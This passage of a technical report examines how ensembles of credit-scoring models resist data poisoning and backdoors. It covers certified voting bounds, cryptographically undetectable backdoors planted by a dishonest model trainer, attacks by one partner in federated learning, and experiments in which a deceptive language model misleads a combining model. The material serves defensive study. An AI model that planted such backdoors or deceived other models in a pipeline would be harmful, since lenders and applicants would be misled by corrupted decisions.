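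A certificate also covers the worst choice of corrupted member for each application. In the previous section's ensemble of five independent members, each 80% accurate, at least four members are right on 73.7% of applications, so no single corrupted member could change the lender's correct decision on those applications. If one particular member is always wrong, the ensemble's accuracy is 81.9%. The certified figure is lower because it allows for a different corrupted member on every application.

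### Why a random forest has no such certificate

Each tree in a random forest also trains on its own sample, but the samples overlap. As calculated earlier, each record is used to train about 63% of the trees, so one poisoned record reaches about 316 trees in a forest of 500. Even a unanimous vote tolerates at most 250 corrupted trees, so the lender cannot prove by counting votes that a decision would survive one poisoned record. In practice, one bad loan will rarely change the decision, since most trees would vote as before.

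Training each member on a smaller sample reduces the share of members that a poisoned record can reach. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave each member only 100 records from MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. One poisoned record then reaches about 0.17% of the members, and 100 reach about 15%. Each affected member can narrow the lead by two votes, so 100 poisoned records cannot overturn a lead of more than about 31 percentage points. With 1,000 members, the ensemble's predictions were both correct and certified against 100 poisoned records for 91.1% of the test images. If the sample is as large as the data set, as in a random forest, their formula cannot certify a prediction against a single edited record, even if the vote is unanimous.

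Jia and colleagues estimate the vote shares from a limited number of random samples, so their certificates hold only with high probability, whereas those from partition aggregation are exact.

Training each member on a small sample goes against the usual advice for accuracy. Levine and Feizi cite a recommendation to use half the data for each member, but one poisoned record would then be in the training data of half the ensemble.

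### The cost in accuracy

A vote among k members can tolerate at most k/2 corrupted ones, so larger certificates need more members, but each member then has fewer records to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs with 50,000 training images.

| Data | Members | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Added or deleted records tolerated on half the test images |
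|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On the easy task, a vote among weak members stays accurate and the certificates grow. On the harder task, the members become so inaccurate that their votes are widely split, and increasing their number from 50 to 250 worsens both accuracy and certificates.

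Results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. In that case, Levine and Feizi let every member learn general features from all the images, without their labels, and divide only the labels among the members. On CIFAR-10, a vote of 1,000 such members was right on 89.0% of the test images, and for half of the test images it would stay right even if up to 392 training labels were changed. This variant relies on the unlabelled data being clean. In lending, that would mean trusting everything in the loan file except whether the borrower repaid, which is hard to justify where applicants supply part of the file.

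In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a steeper loss of accuracy on networks of linked items, where labels are scarce. One of their data sets, Cora-ML, has 2,810 items in seven classes and 843 training labels. A single model classified 78.8% of the test items correctly. With 80 partitions, each member had about ten labels, and the vote was correct on only about 40% of the test items. With 100 partitions, accuracy was just over 20%.

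The researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy, typically returning it to between 70% and 80%, by having each member generate extra labels. A member first spreads its few labels along the links to neighbouring items, then trains on the result and adds its most confident predictions as further labels. The certificate remains valid because each member uses only its own labels, plus features and links that the researchers assume to be clean. Lenders have similar unlabelled data in the applications they refused.

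None of these experiments used loan data, where few borrowers default. The Give Me Some Credit data set mentioned earlier has 150,000 borrowers, about 10,000 of whom defaulted. If the data were divided among 25 members, each would get 6,000 borrowers, including about 400 defaulters, which is probably enough for a usable model. With 1,000 members, each would get 150 borrowers, including about ten defaulters.

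With 25 members, however, the certificate can cover at most 12 records, and a fraud ring could easily take out 13 loans. A lender could protect against more false loans with the same 25 members by partitioning its data by source. Gosch and colleagues prove the certificate for any kind of item that may be poisoned, as long as each item is assigned to a part independently of the other items. If the lender treats all the loans from one broker as a single item, a 17 to 8 vote tolerates four dishonest brokers, however many false loans each submits. The parts might then be less alike, which could lower accuracy.

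Computing time is a smaller obstacle. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) gave each member a narrower network to match its smaller share of the data. Training 16 members took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized model. Predictions took up to eight times as long, but still only about two milliseconds per image.

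A better method is unlikely to remove the need for large amounts of data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if accurate prediction takes n clean records, a training set of N records can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. For a lender with 100,000 loans whose models each need 5,000, that ratio is 20. Partition aggregation could then train twenty models on separate loans and certify a decision against at most ten poisoned records. If the conjecture is true, no other method could beat it by more than a constant factor.

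### Exact certificates against changed labels

The basic certificate assumes that a single poisoned record can make a member vote however the attacker likes. This is far too pessimistic for a member trained on thousands of records. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate, for each member and each class, the smallest number of changed labels that would switch that member's vote to that class. They then find the combination of switches that changes the ensemble's decision with the fewest changed labels in total.

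Suppose five members vote 4 to 1 to refuse a loan, and switching the four members in the majority would take 5, 9, 20 and 40 changed labels. The attacker has to switch two of them to get the loan approved, which takes at least 14 changed labels. The decision is therefore safe against up to 13, whereas the basic certificate would guarantee safety against only one.

The method requires full access to each member, including its training data and learning algorithm. A lender could use the method on members it trains itself, but not on a vendor's model that it can only query.

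On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten members tolerated 219 changed labels in the median case, whereas the basic certificate could never exceed five for ten members. An ensemble of 1,000 members of the same kind tolerated 173. On MNIST, 12 members tolerated 356 changed labels and 1,200 members only 82. The larger ensembles divided the data so finely that one changed label could switch each member's vote, so the extra calculation gained nothing over the basic certificate.

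These comparisons hold the type of member fixed. Their results are not the best for the task, since Levine and Feizi's 1,000 members of a different type had already reached 392 on CIFAR-10. The pattern also depends on how strongly training limits the influence of individual records. When the limits were weak, adding partitions helped at first.

The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which real networks approximate better as they get wider. For ordinary networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use looser bounds. The method covers only changed labels, not added records or altered features.

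In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. In telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, the single model still had a certified accuracy of almost 80% at the point where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero. If a model is already hard to poison, splitting its data may only weaken it. But this comparison applies to poisoned labels, and if an attacker tampers with a finished model instead, a lender with a single model has no other votes to rely on.

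### When certificates fail

The proof requires that corruption in one part of the system stays there, but members often share more than their developers realise. For example, Levine and Feizi reused published code that was meant to train on a subset of the images but scaled the pixel values using averages from the whole training set. They recalculated the averages for each part, since otherwise a poisoned image could have influenced every member. A lender that scales income by its average over all loans before partitioning them would make the same mistake.

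Pretrained networks are a more serious risk. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of poisoning attacks, describes attacks on pretraining data whose effects persist after a developer trains the network further on clean data. It also notes that developers mostly start from a few standard public models, so one attack can break many systems. If 15 of an ensemble's 25 members start from the same corrupted network, the attacker may control 15 votes, however carefully the lender has partitioned its own loans.

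A corrupted combiner defeats the certificate, because whoever controls the vote count can report any result. If the combiner is trained, poisoned records can also corrupt it directly, and the number of corrupted members then no longer limits the damage.

The method still works with unequal weights, but the certificates are smaller. The winning side's lead must exceed twice the weight of its heaviest member for the result to survive the corruption of any one member. If the members have the earlier weights of 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8%, and the three heaviest vote to refuse, they win by 80% to 20%. That is the same proportion as a 4 to 1 vote with equal weights, which one switch could not overturn. With these weights, if the heaviest member switches, the result becomes 45% to 55% and the lender grants the loan.

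Averaging can give even weaker protection. As the previous section showed, one member of five can push the average past a cut-off of 0.20 for every applicant, so no approval based on that average can have a certificate. If the lender used the median instead, each decision would have the same certificate as in a majority vote.

Protection weakens when the members' training data overlap. If each record can reach up to d members, Gosch and colleagues' version of the theorem divides the number of poisoned records the vote can tolerate by d. A 17 to 8 vote tolerates four poisoned records when each reaches one member, two when each reaches two, and none when each reaches five.

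The certificate also covers backdoors, because the trigger should not affect members trained without poisoned data. Wang and Feizi state that this requires a trigger that works only when somebody has poisoned the training data. If a pattern in the application misleads most members without any poisoning, through a weakness they all share, the certificate gives no protection. It also fails if a majority of the members learn the trigger from poisoned records. In an ensemble of 25, thirteen well-placed records could in principle be enough, although each member would probably need more than one to learn a backdoor.

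Even a valid certificate proves only that a decision would not change. The decision may still be wrong or biased, with or without an attack.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A lender cannot always protect an ensemble by inspecting each member and removing the corrupted ones, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their motivating example, a bank pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier that uses the customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount. The bank tests the classifier on loans it has held back and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has planted a backdoor and sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers how to change a few digits of their application, perhaps the last digits of the loan amount, so that the bank approves the loan.

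In their definition, the dishonest trainer produces a classifier together with a secret key. Anybody with the key can slightly alter any application to get the opposite decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell this classifier from one that an honest trainer would have produced. The result depends on what the inspector can see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) distinguishes two cases. A black-box inspector can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, while a white-box inspector sees every parameter and the training data.

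The first construction applies when the bank can only query the model. It works for any classifier, including boosted trees, and uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. Snoogle adds a step to the classifier that checks whether some fields of each application contain a valid signature for the message in other fields. If they do, the step overrides the normal decision. If not, the original classifier decides.

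An ordinary application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, and the bank cannot forge one. The bank therefore cannot find an application on which the altered and original classifiers differ, however many it tries. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography depends on that assumption.

Seeing other people's altered applications does not help anyone create a new one, so Snoogle's customers could not resell the service. The researchers did not try to hide the checking step from someone who reads the model's code. A bank with the full model might therefore notice something suspicious in it, but still could not find an application that triggers it. A short application form may also have too little room for a signature, which usually takes several hundred bits.

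**If the bank can see everything.** The second construction is harder to find but works only for particular kinds of model. One of them is a simple neural network with a single hidden layer:

decision = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the application, the trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and only the weights wᵢ come from training. Snoogle uses the bank's data and follows the prescribed training procedure exactly, except that it cheats when drawing the random numbers. Its numbers look like ordinary random draws but have a regular pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an application shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each cosine, and therefore of the whole sum, which reverses the decision.

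Finding the pattern would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Other researchers had already proved that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar construction, for neural networks with a different activation function, relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden cluster in a random graph.

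This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version because its key is the same for every application. A customer who compares an original application with its altered version can work out the key and use it on any other application.

The guarantee is also weaker for small models. It applies as the number of features grows large, but ordinary computers can solve lattice problems with a few dozen dimensions, so an attacker could hide very little in a scorecard with 30 features.

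*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proofs are also limited to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the work to deep networks. It also describes an earlier extension that can hide backdoors in a class of neural networks and in language models, but relies on a form of program scrambling that is still far too slow for practical use. None of these results proves that white-box inspection must fail for the boosted trees that lenders commonly use.

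Goldwasser and colleagues rule out a test that catches every backdoor, but detectors may still catch ordinary ones, whose designers did not use cryptography. Their result also affects certificates for a single supplied model. Suppose a training method produces classifiers whose decisions small changes to the application can never reverse. A dishonest trainer could then supply a classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from these, even though small changes could reverse every decision it makes.

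Recent advances in cryptography do not seem to undermine these results. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI models had found a quantum method that solves some lattice problems faster, but only at sizes far beyond practical use. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in lattices with special structure, while three companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The backdoor proof relies on lattices in general, so it belongs with the unstructured kind. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the backdoor paper's four authors, called the attack "very, very theoretical" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

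In December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A backdoor built on a broken signature scheme could become detectable, but the construction works with essentially any scheme, so an attacker could use another.

### Limiting the damage without finding the backdoor

Training the model further on the bank's own loans can fail to disable a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

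The bank could also demand proof that the provider ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. This would not stop the second construction unless the bank also controlled the random numbers used in training. Such proof helps only when the provider supplies computing power alone, and many banks also pay for expertise.

The paper's third suggestion is to add random noise to each application several times and average the results. This blocks any backdoor triggered by changes that are small compared with the noise. Rounding the loan amount to the nearest hundred would similarly remove a trigger hidden in its last two digits. But a provider who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger that needs larger changes, and too much noise makes the model useless.

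Voting limits the damage from any kind of backdoor, including one that nobody can detect. If Snoogle supplies one of five members, its secret key controls one vote. An application that the members would refuse by 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 stays refused, provided the small alterations to it do not change the other members' votes. By the earlier calculation, a backdoor that always works on its own member gets only 18% of bad applications approved when the five members are independent and 80% accurate. Snoogle could no longer guarantee approval, though it could still sell its service to borderline applicants. If the lender averaged log-odds instead of counting votes, Snoogle could use the same key to produce almost any score.

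This protection requires independent sources of corruption, not independent errors. If the models of two honest vendors make the same mistakes, Snoogle still controls neither vote. But two vendors whose models look quite different may both depend on the same pretrained network or subcontractor, and then one attacker can control both. A theorem cannot establish whether vendors share such a source, so the lender has to find out where each model and its training data came from.

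Partitioning the lender's own data does not help against a dishonest trainer either. If the lender divides its loans into 25 parts but sends every part to Snoogle for training, Snoogle can plant the same backdoor in all 25 members.

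## Experiments in which one participant controls the joint result

Certificates rely on counting votes, so they do not apply when participants send numbers or text to a trained combiner. Most evidence about what one dishonest participant can do in such a system comes from experiments. Pang and colleagues' study of vertical federated learning is the closest to credit scoring. In it, a bank and a financial technology company (fintech) hold different features of the same people. The attacker controls only the fintech's input when the partners make a decision. The training data are clean and both local models work as intended. But the fintech sends the coordinator only its local model's output, so controlling the input has the same effect as corrupting one of two members.

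### Inputs that make the bank's data irrelevant

An adversarial dominating input keeps the variance of the joint output over the bank's ordinary records below a small number ε, so nearly all of those records lead to the same result.

Joint logistic regression shows why such inputs exist. Each partner multiplies its features by their coefficients and adds them up, and the coordinator adds the two sums:

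log-odds of repayment = a (from the fintech) + b (from the bank)

Suppose b lies between −2 and +3 for all the bank's customers, and the lender requires odds of 16 to 1, which is 2.77 in log-odds. If the fintech contributes a = 1, the total lies between −1 and 4, and who gets a loan depends on the bank's data. If it contributes a = 5, the total is at least 3 and every customer gets a loan. The estimated probability of repayment still varies a little, from 95.3% to 99.97%. At a = 10, that probability is at least 99.97% for everyone.

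Pang and colleagues prove that the variance shrinks towards zero as the fintech's term becomes more extreme. A dominating input therefore exists for any ε, provided the fintech's features have some weight in the model and can take any value. They prove the same for a simple neural network. If the features must stay within limits, the proof only gives conditions that guarantee a dominating input exists, so experiments are needed to measure how common such inputs are.

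The coordinator could limit the fintech's term to the range seen in training, much as a lender can clip log-odds. If honest values of *a* never exceed 2, this limit keeps the total for the riskiest bank customers from rising above 0, so they are still refused. The researchers did not test this defence.

### Success rates on credit data

In the experiments, an input counted as dominating if it forced one chosen classification for at least 95% of the bank's test records, or 99% under a stricter threshold. One of the six data sets, Credit, covers 30,000 credit card clients and whether they defaulted. On this data set, the fintech held 13 features and the bank 10, and they trained a joint logistic regression.

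In the more realistic version of the attack, the fintech sees only the joint results. A few accomplices give it about 20 records that they have also submitted to the bank. The fintech observes how the joint result responds to small changes in these records, and adjusts its own input until the bank's data no longer affect that result. Another version gives the fintech full access to the bank's model. In both versions, changes to the fintech's features were either unrestricted or limited according to how much each feature normally varies.

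| Fintech's input on Credit | Dominates 95% of bank records | Dominates 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered record | 25.0% | 2.1% |
| Random values from the normal range | 52.7% | not reported |
| Ordinary adversarial example | 13.0% | not reported |
| Attack seeing only results, limited changes | 54.1% | 41.1% |
| Attack seeing only results, any change | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| Attack with full access, limited changes | 87.6% | 52.6% |

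The first row shows that the lower threshold is too easy to meet on this data set. An unaltered fintech record produced the same classification with 82% of the bank's records on average, and a quarter of such records already counted as dominating. At that threshold, the realistic attack with limited changes did barely better than random values. It was much more clearly successful at the stricter threshold, where it raised the rate from 2.1% to 41.1%. Random values also do not let the attacker choose the result. These rates do not separate forced "will repay" results from forced "will default" ones, and the more common result is probably easier to force.

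On the Credit dataset, the attack hardly depended on the accomplices. When the fintech knew only the range of each bank feature and made up the 20 records, the attack still succeeded 54.0% and 41.2% of the time. The attack does not work without any information about the bank's data.

The other tabular data set used with logistic regression, Vehicle, has 946 records of vehicle outline measurements, and few of its unaltered records dominate. On Vehicle, the realistic attack with limited changes succeeded 87.1% of the time at the lower threshold and 60.0% at the higher one. On MNIST, where each partner held half of the image of a handwritten digit, it succeeded 33.9% and 4.9% of the time. The accomplices mattered more on these data sets. Replacing their records with made-up ones reduced the success rate at the lower threshold to 57.2% on Vehicle and 15.5% on MNIST.

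Ordinary adversarial examples did poorly because they target one particular bank record. On average across all six data sets, 3% of these examples reached the 95% threshold, compared with 11% of random inputs and 59% of inputs from the full-access attack with limited changes.

Pang and colleagues also adapted fuzz testing, in which software developers look for flaws by repeatedly altering a program's inputs and keeping those that reach new parts of its code. In their version, the bank reports a measure of how strongly its data affect the result, and the test keeps changes that lower it. This requires the bank's cooperation, so the method is for finding weaknesses before an attacker does. It found 2,320 dominating inputs in 92 hours, 1,689 at the 95% threshold and 631 at 99%. On Credit, two-hour runs that started from 500 records found 235 at the lower threshold and 136 at the higher. A quarter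 of unaltered Credit records already dominate at the lower threshold, so some of the 235 may have needed little change.

### What the attacker gains, and what limits it

A dishonest partner can increase its income as well as control decisions, because such partnerships often pay each partner for how much its data contributed to a prediction. The researchers estimated that the fintech's share of the payments on Credit would rise from 46% to 86%. The same method could force refusals for chosen applicants, but the researchers did not test its effect on bias. A later section covers how other attacks by a single participant affect bias.

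A partner's power depends on how much of the data it holds. When one partner had 19 of the 28 columns of each MNIST image, 72% of its unaltered images already dominated the result, compared with under 1% when the columns were split equally. Adding partners makes the attack less successful. With full access and limited changes, its success rate at the 95% threshold on MNIST fell from 34.5% with two partners to 9.4% with three and 3.2% with five. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it fell from 98.9% with two partners to 51.2% with three, but only to 49.3% with five. These tests used only images, so it is unclear how quickly a third or fourth data provider would reduce the danger in credit scoring.

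The defences gave limited protection:

- **Detection.** A detector that grouped the fintech's local outputs into clusters told attacks from ordinary inputs on Credit with an accuracy of 72% to 77%, where guessing would give 50%. It needed examples already marked as attacks, as well as access to the fintech's local outputs.
- **Adversarial training.** Training the model to resist ordinary adversarial examples lowered the full-access attack's success on Credit from 52.6% to 40.8% at the stricter threshold. At the lower one, success rose from 87.6% to 96.0%.
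- **Retraining on known attacks.** Further training on dominating inputs that the researchers had already found disabled 64% of them on MNIST and 94% on CIFAR-10. An attacker could still search for new ones. Retraining also works by giving the honest partner more influence, which that partner could later abuse.

Inspecting the fintech's raw inputs may not help much either. A classifier trained to distinguish inputs altered within the limits from ordinary ones scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the limits apply to each feature separately. A lender could also compare features with each other, with earlier submissions for the same person, or with the applicant's documents, and the experiments included no such checks.

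The experiments also covered only logistic regression and neural networks. In a decision tree that several partners build together, each partner controls some of the branching points. Pang and colleagues note that a dishonest partner could steer the path of any applicant who reaches one of its points, but not the others. They did not test this, although tree models are common in lending.

### A backdoor planted by one partner during training

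To use a dominating input, the fintech must find a suitable set of values for a model that others trained honestly. A partner that is dishonest from the start can instead train the joint model to respond to a trigger. Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro (2023) tested this in *BadVFL* with one partner that corrupts its own training data and controls its own local model, but has no access to the other partners' data or to the coordinator.

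The attacker's main difficulty is that only the coordinator has the labels, so the attacker first guesses them using a few labelled examples of its own and its local model's outputs. It then chooses a source class and a target class, such as defaulters and people who repay. It alters some target-class records so that its local model's outputs for them resemble those for source-class records with the trigger. Because the coordinator gives these altered records their correct labels, the joint model learns to associate the trigger with the target class.

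With two partners and 10% of the target-class records altered, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 85%, and clean accuracy fell from 81% to 77%. On Criteo, a tabular dataset of advertisement clicks, the success rate was 79%, and clean accuracy fell from 71% to 67%. The Criteo success rate is harder to interpret because a model with 71% accuracy on a yes-or-no question misclassifies many records without any trigger. The experiments used no credit data.

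A simple range check would catch the trigger on Criteo, because the attacker set half of the dataset's numerical features to a fixed value outside their usual range. The result also depended heavily on when the attacker switched from guessing labels to altering records during the 100 rounds of training. The attack reached 20% when the switch came after round 10, 79% after round 70, and 51% after round 90. The researchers could try several switching points, but a real attacker would have to choose one in advance.

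Having more partners did not stop the attack in these experiments. One attacker among ten reached a 77% success rate on CIFAR-10, with twice the share of altered records. When the coordinator added random noise to the partners' outputs, the two-partner success rate fell from 85% to 42%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Discarding the most unusual training records reduced it to 34%, but the coordinator had been told how many records the attacker had altered.

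### A less favourable re-test in 2026

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks, including the one by Naseri and colleagues, under identical training conditions. The third column of the table below shows one divided by the number of classes, which is roughly what a trigger with no effect would score.

| Data set | Partners | No effect | Naseri and colleagues' attack | Best of nine attacks |
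|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10% | 15% | 92% |
| Satellite | 16 | 25% | 8% | 100% |
| KUHAR | 2 | 6% | 5% | 72% |
| PTB-XL | 3 | 20% | 20% | 99% |
| Vehicle (a different, larger set) | 2 | 33% | 37% | 96% |
| NUS-WIDE | 5 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The attack that had reached 85% on CIFAR-10 scored 15% there and had no clear effect on the other five data sets. Part of the gap comes from how the two studies measured success. Naseri and colleagues used one source class and one target class, while Zhao and colleagues averaged over classes. The re-test also used different networks and the same training settings for every attack. Even so, the original figure is a poor guide to what one partner could achieve elsewhere. (A different attack that is also called BadVFL, from *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (2023), scored 57% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on NUS-WIDE.)

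The last column shows that one partner among sixteen can still plant an effective backdoor. The two most effective attacks, BackSplitVFL and LMP, put the trigger directly into the numbers the partner sends to the coordinator, rather than into its features. The partner's local model therefore cannot weaken the signal, and range checks on features would miss it. Some attacks were erratic. BAEVFL fell from 100% success to 0% between two consecutive passes through the training data, and was back at 100% two passes later.

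Zhao and colleagues conclude that none of the nine attacks is practical, because all of them assume that the attacker knows something about the task, such as which training records belong to the target class. They add that the coordinator does not have to tell its partners even what it is predicting. This objection seems weaker in lending, because a fintech that supplies data for credit scores would normally know what the scores are for and may have its own records of who failed to repay.

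Their other objection applies to lending too. Whenever an attack worked well, the corrupted outputs were so large that a simple measure of size separated them almost perfectly from ordinary ones. None of the nine attacks combined high success with good concealment, though an attacker who expected such a check might find a less visible trigger.

The eight defences tested performed poorly. On the Vehicle dataset, VFLMonitor reduced the attack's average success rate from 74% to 29%, which is no better for the attacker than a trigger with no effect. But the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 84 to 63 on clean records and was only 32 on records with the trigger. For a lender, this would mean that an attacker could no longer choose the decision on a record with the trigger, but the decision would usually still be wrong. All these tests used neural networks,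 and none used lending data.

### Mixtures of language models

The joint models discussed so far combine numbers, which a coordinator can at least measure and cap. In Wolf and colleagues' system, described earlier, the members exchange text. Three language models answer, a second layer of three revises the answers, and a seventh model combines them.

Voting gives each member a fixed share of the decision, and averaging limits how far one member can move the result. Neither limit applies to a combiner that reads the members' arguments. One persuasive but wrong argument can outweigh two correct ones, and it can also include criticism of the others' reasoning.

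Wolf and colleagues measured the effect of such attacks with 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. In the set-up below, one of the six models, in the second layer, was deceptive. All six had the whole passage and the five honest models also had the correct answer, but the combiner had neither.

| Combining model | All honest | One argues for a wrong answer | One also argues against the right answer |
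|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% |

If the three models in the second layer had voted for the answers they were told to support, the right answer would have won two to one every time. The errors in the last column therefore come from letting a model judge the arguments. Most of the damage came from arguing against the right answer, which a model cannot do when it only votes.

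These losses are much smaller than the fall from 92.8% to 44.3% reported earlier. In that case a different combiner, Mixtral 8x22B, had to rely on models that each had only part of the passage. An honest model could not always refute a false claim, because the relevant text might have been in another model's part. The deception did more harm than the missing text, since accuracy rose by 45 percentage points when the researchers removed both the deceptive model and its part of the passage. The setup resembles a credit partnership in which each company sees only its own data, except that credit models do not exchange persuasive arguments.

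The effect of a model's position depended on whether it read the other models' answers. With three deceptive models that argued against the right answer and a 70B combiner, accuracy was 23% when the deceptive models made up the first layer and 64% when they made up the second, even though in the second case the combiner read only text from deceptive models. Those models had read honest answers first, which made their own arguments less misleading. When the researchers hid the first layer's answers from them, deceptive models did more harm in the second layer than in the first.

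**Size of the models.** In the reading test, larger combiners resisted deception better, though most of the improvement came between 8 and 70 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open questions, a larger combiner gave better answers but lost about as much to one deceptive model as a smaller one did. The size of the deceptive model mattered more. Turning one second-layer model from honest to deceptive lowered the win rate by 7.0 percentage points if it was Llama 8B and by 11.3 if it was Llama 405B. The larger drop, from 49.2% to 37.9% as reported earlier, left the system no better than its combiner alone, which scored 38.1%. Corrupting the most capable member therefore does the most damage, as in a weighted vote, although here nobody has assigned that member a greater weight.

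### How much the defences recovered

Wolf and colleagues tried four defences, none of which requires knowing which model is deceptive. The simplest effective one converts the three second-layer answers into vectors that represent their meaning, sorts them into two clusters and discards the smaller cluster. In the reading test with divided passages, this raised accuracy from 44% to 82%, against 92% when all models were honest. On AlpacaEval it restored the win rate to 50.2%, slightly above the original 49.2%.

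Another defence runs the combiner on all seven non-empty subsets of the three answers and takes a majority vote among the results. It raised accuracy in the reading test only to 61%, probably because four of the subsets contain the deceptive answer, which would win the vote four to three if the combiner always followed it. Clustering the seven results, discarding the smaller cluster and passing the larger one to the combiner raised accuracy to 80%. When the combiner instead received all the answers, labelled by cluster, accuracy was 55%.

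Discarding the smaller cluster assumes that the majority is honest and right. If two of the three second-layer models were deceptive and gave similar answers, the filter would remove the honest one. Language models often make the same mistakes, so the filter could also remove the only correct answer when two honest models are wrong in the same way. The reported results for these defences involve a single deceptive model.

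*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) later tested combiners that receive information only from one "worker" model, so they have no honest answers to compare when an attacker corrupts it. Five combiners from three companies were wrong in 95% to 98% of cases with a corrupted worker, but in none of 780 cases with an honest one. The models form a chain rather than a mixture, so this does not replicate Wolf and colleagues' experiment, but it does show that changing the combiner achieves little when all its information comes from a corrupted source.

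The same paper tested two ways of checking a worker's claims, with 40 cases for each. Without a check, 15 attacks succeeded. Requiring the worker to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and simply warning a checker that stored information might be unreliable reduced it to 1. The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether quoting the record adds anything to a plain warning.

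Two other proposals also limit or remove a member's influence. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) identifies malicious models and excludes them from the final majority vote. *MiniRep* (2026) bases each model's influence on its reputation, and its threat model includes an attacker who behaves honestly until that reputation is high. A lender that weights members by past accuracy faces the same problem, because a corrupted member can perform well for months before an attacker uses its trigger.

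## Experiments with backdoors in the models that lenders use

Most credit models use tabular data, with a row for each applicant and a column for each feature, so a backdoor's trigger is a value or combination of values that can appear in an application. Researchers have planted such backdoors in boosted trees and neural networks, often with success rates above 95%. But in most of these experiments, the attacker poisoned the data used to train the whole model, so their results do not apply to an attacker who corrupts only one member of an ensemble and can usually achieve much less.

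### What a trigger looks like in a table

An attacker can put a small patch in the corner of a photograph without changing what the picture shows. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) explains why a trigger is harder to hide in a table. Each column has its own range, so a value that is ordinary for a debt would be absurd for an age. A category must come from a fixed list, and software often stores it as a row of zeros with a single 1. A careless trigger could add a second 1 and describe somebody who both owns and rents their home. Columns have no spatial arrangement, so a model cannot learn a trigger as a shape. Some columns also matter so much that changing one alters the decision even without a backdoor.

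Pleiter and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger. An out-of-bounds trigger is a value that never occurs in the data. They used one that exceeded the column's maximum by 10% of the column's range. Models learn this kind of trigger easily, but a simple range check would catch it. An in-bounds trigger is a rare combination of ordinary values. For this, they took the three columns that mattered most for the prediction, used the most common value in each, and checked that no clean record had all three.

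The attacker also needs people who can use the trigger. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024) notes in an insurance case study that applicants can misstate their weight slightly without raising suspicion, but a false age would invalidate the contract. If the trigger is a particular city, sex and illness, only people who match all three can use it without lying. The attacker therefore has to know who will benefit before poisoning the data, and may need several backdoors to make much money.

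Preprocessing can delete a trigger before the model learns it. If a lender removes duplicate records, a hundred identical poisoned records become one. For one of their neural networks, Kühlem and colleagues gave each city its own column, then dropped the columns that correlated only weakly with the outcome. This would have removed any trigger that relied on a dropped city. An attacker who does not know these steps cannot be sure that any of the trigger will survive, unless they can query the finished model.

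### Experiments with poisoned training data

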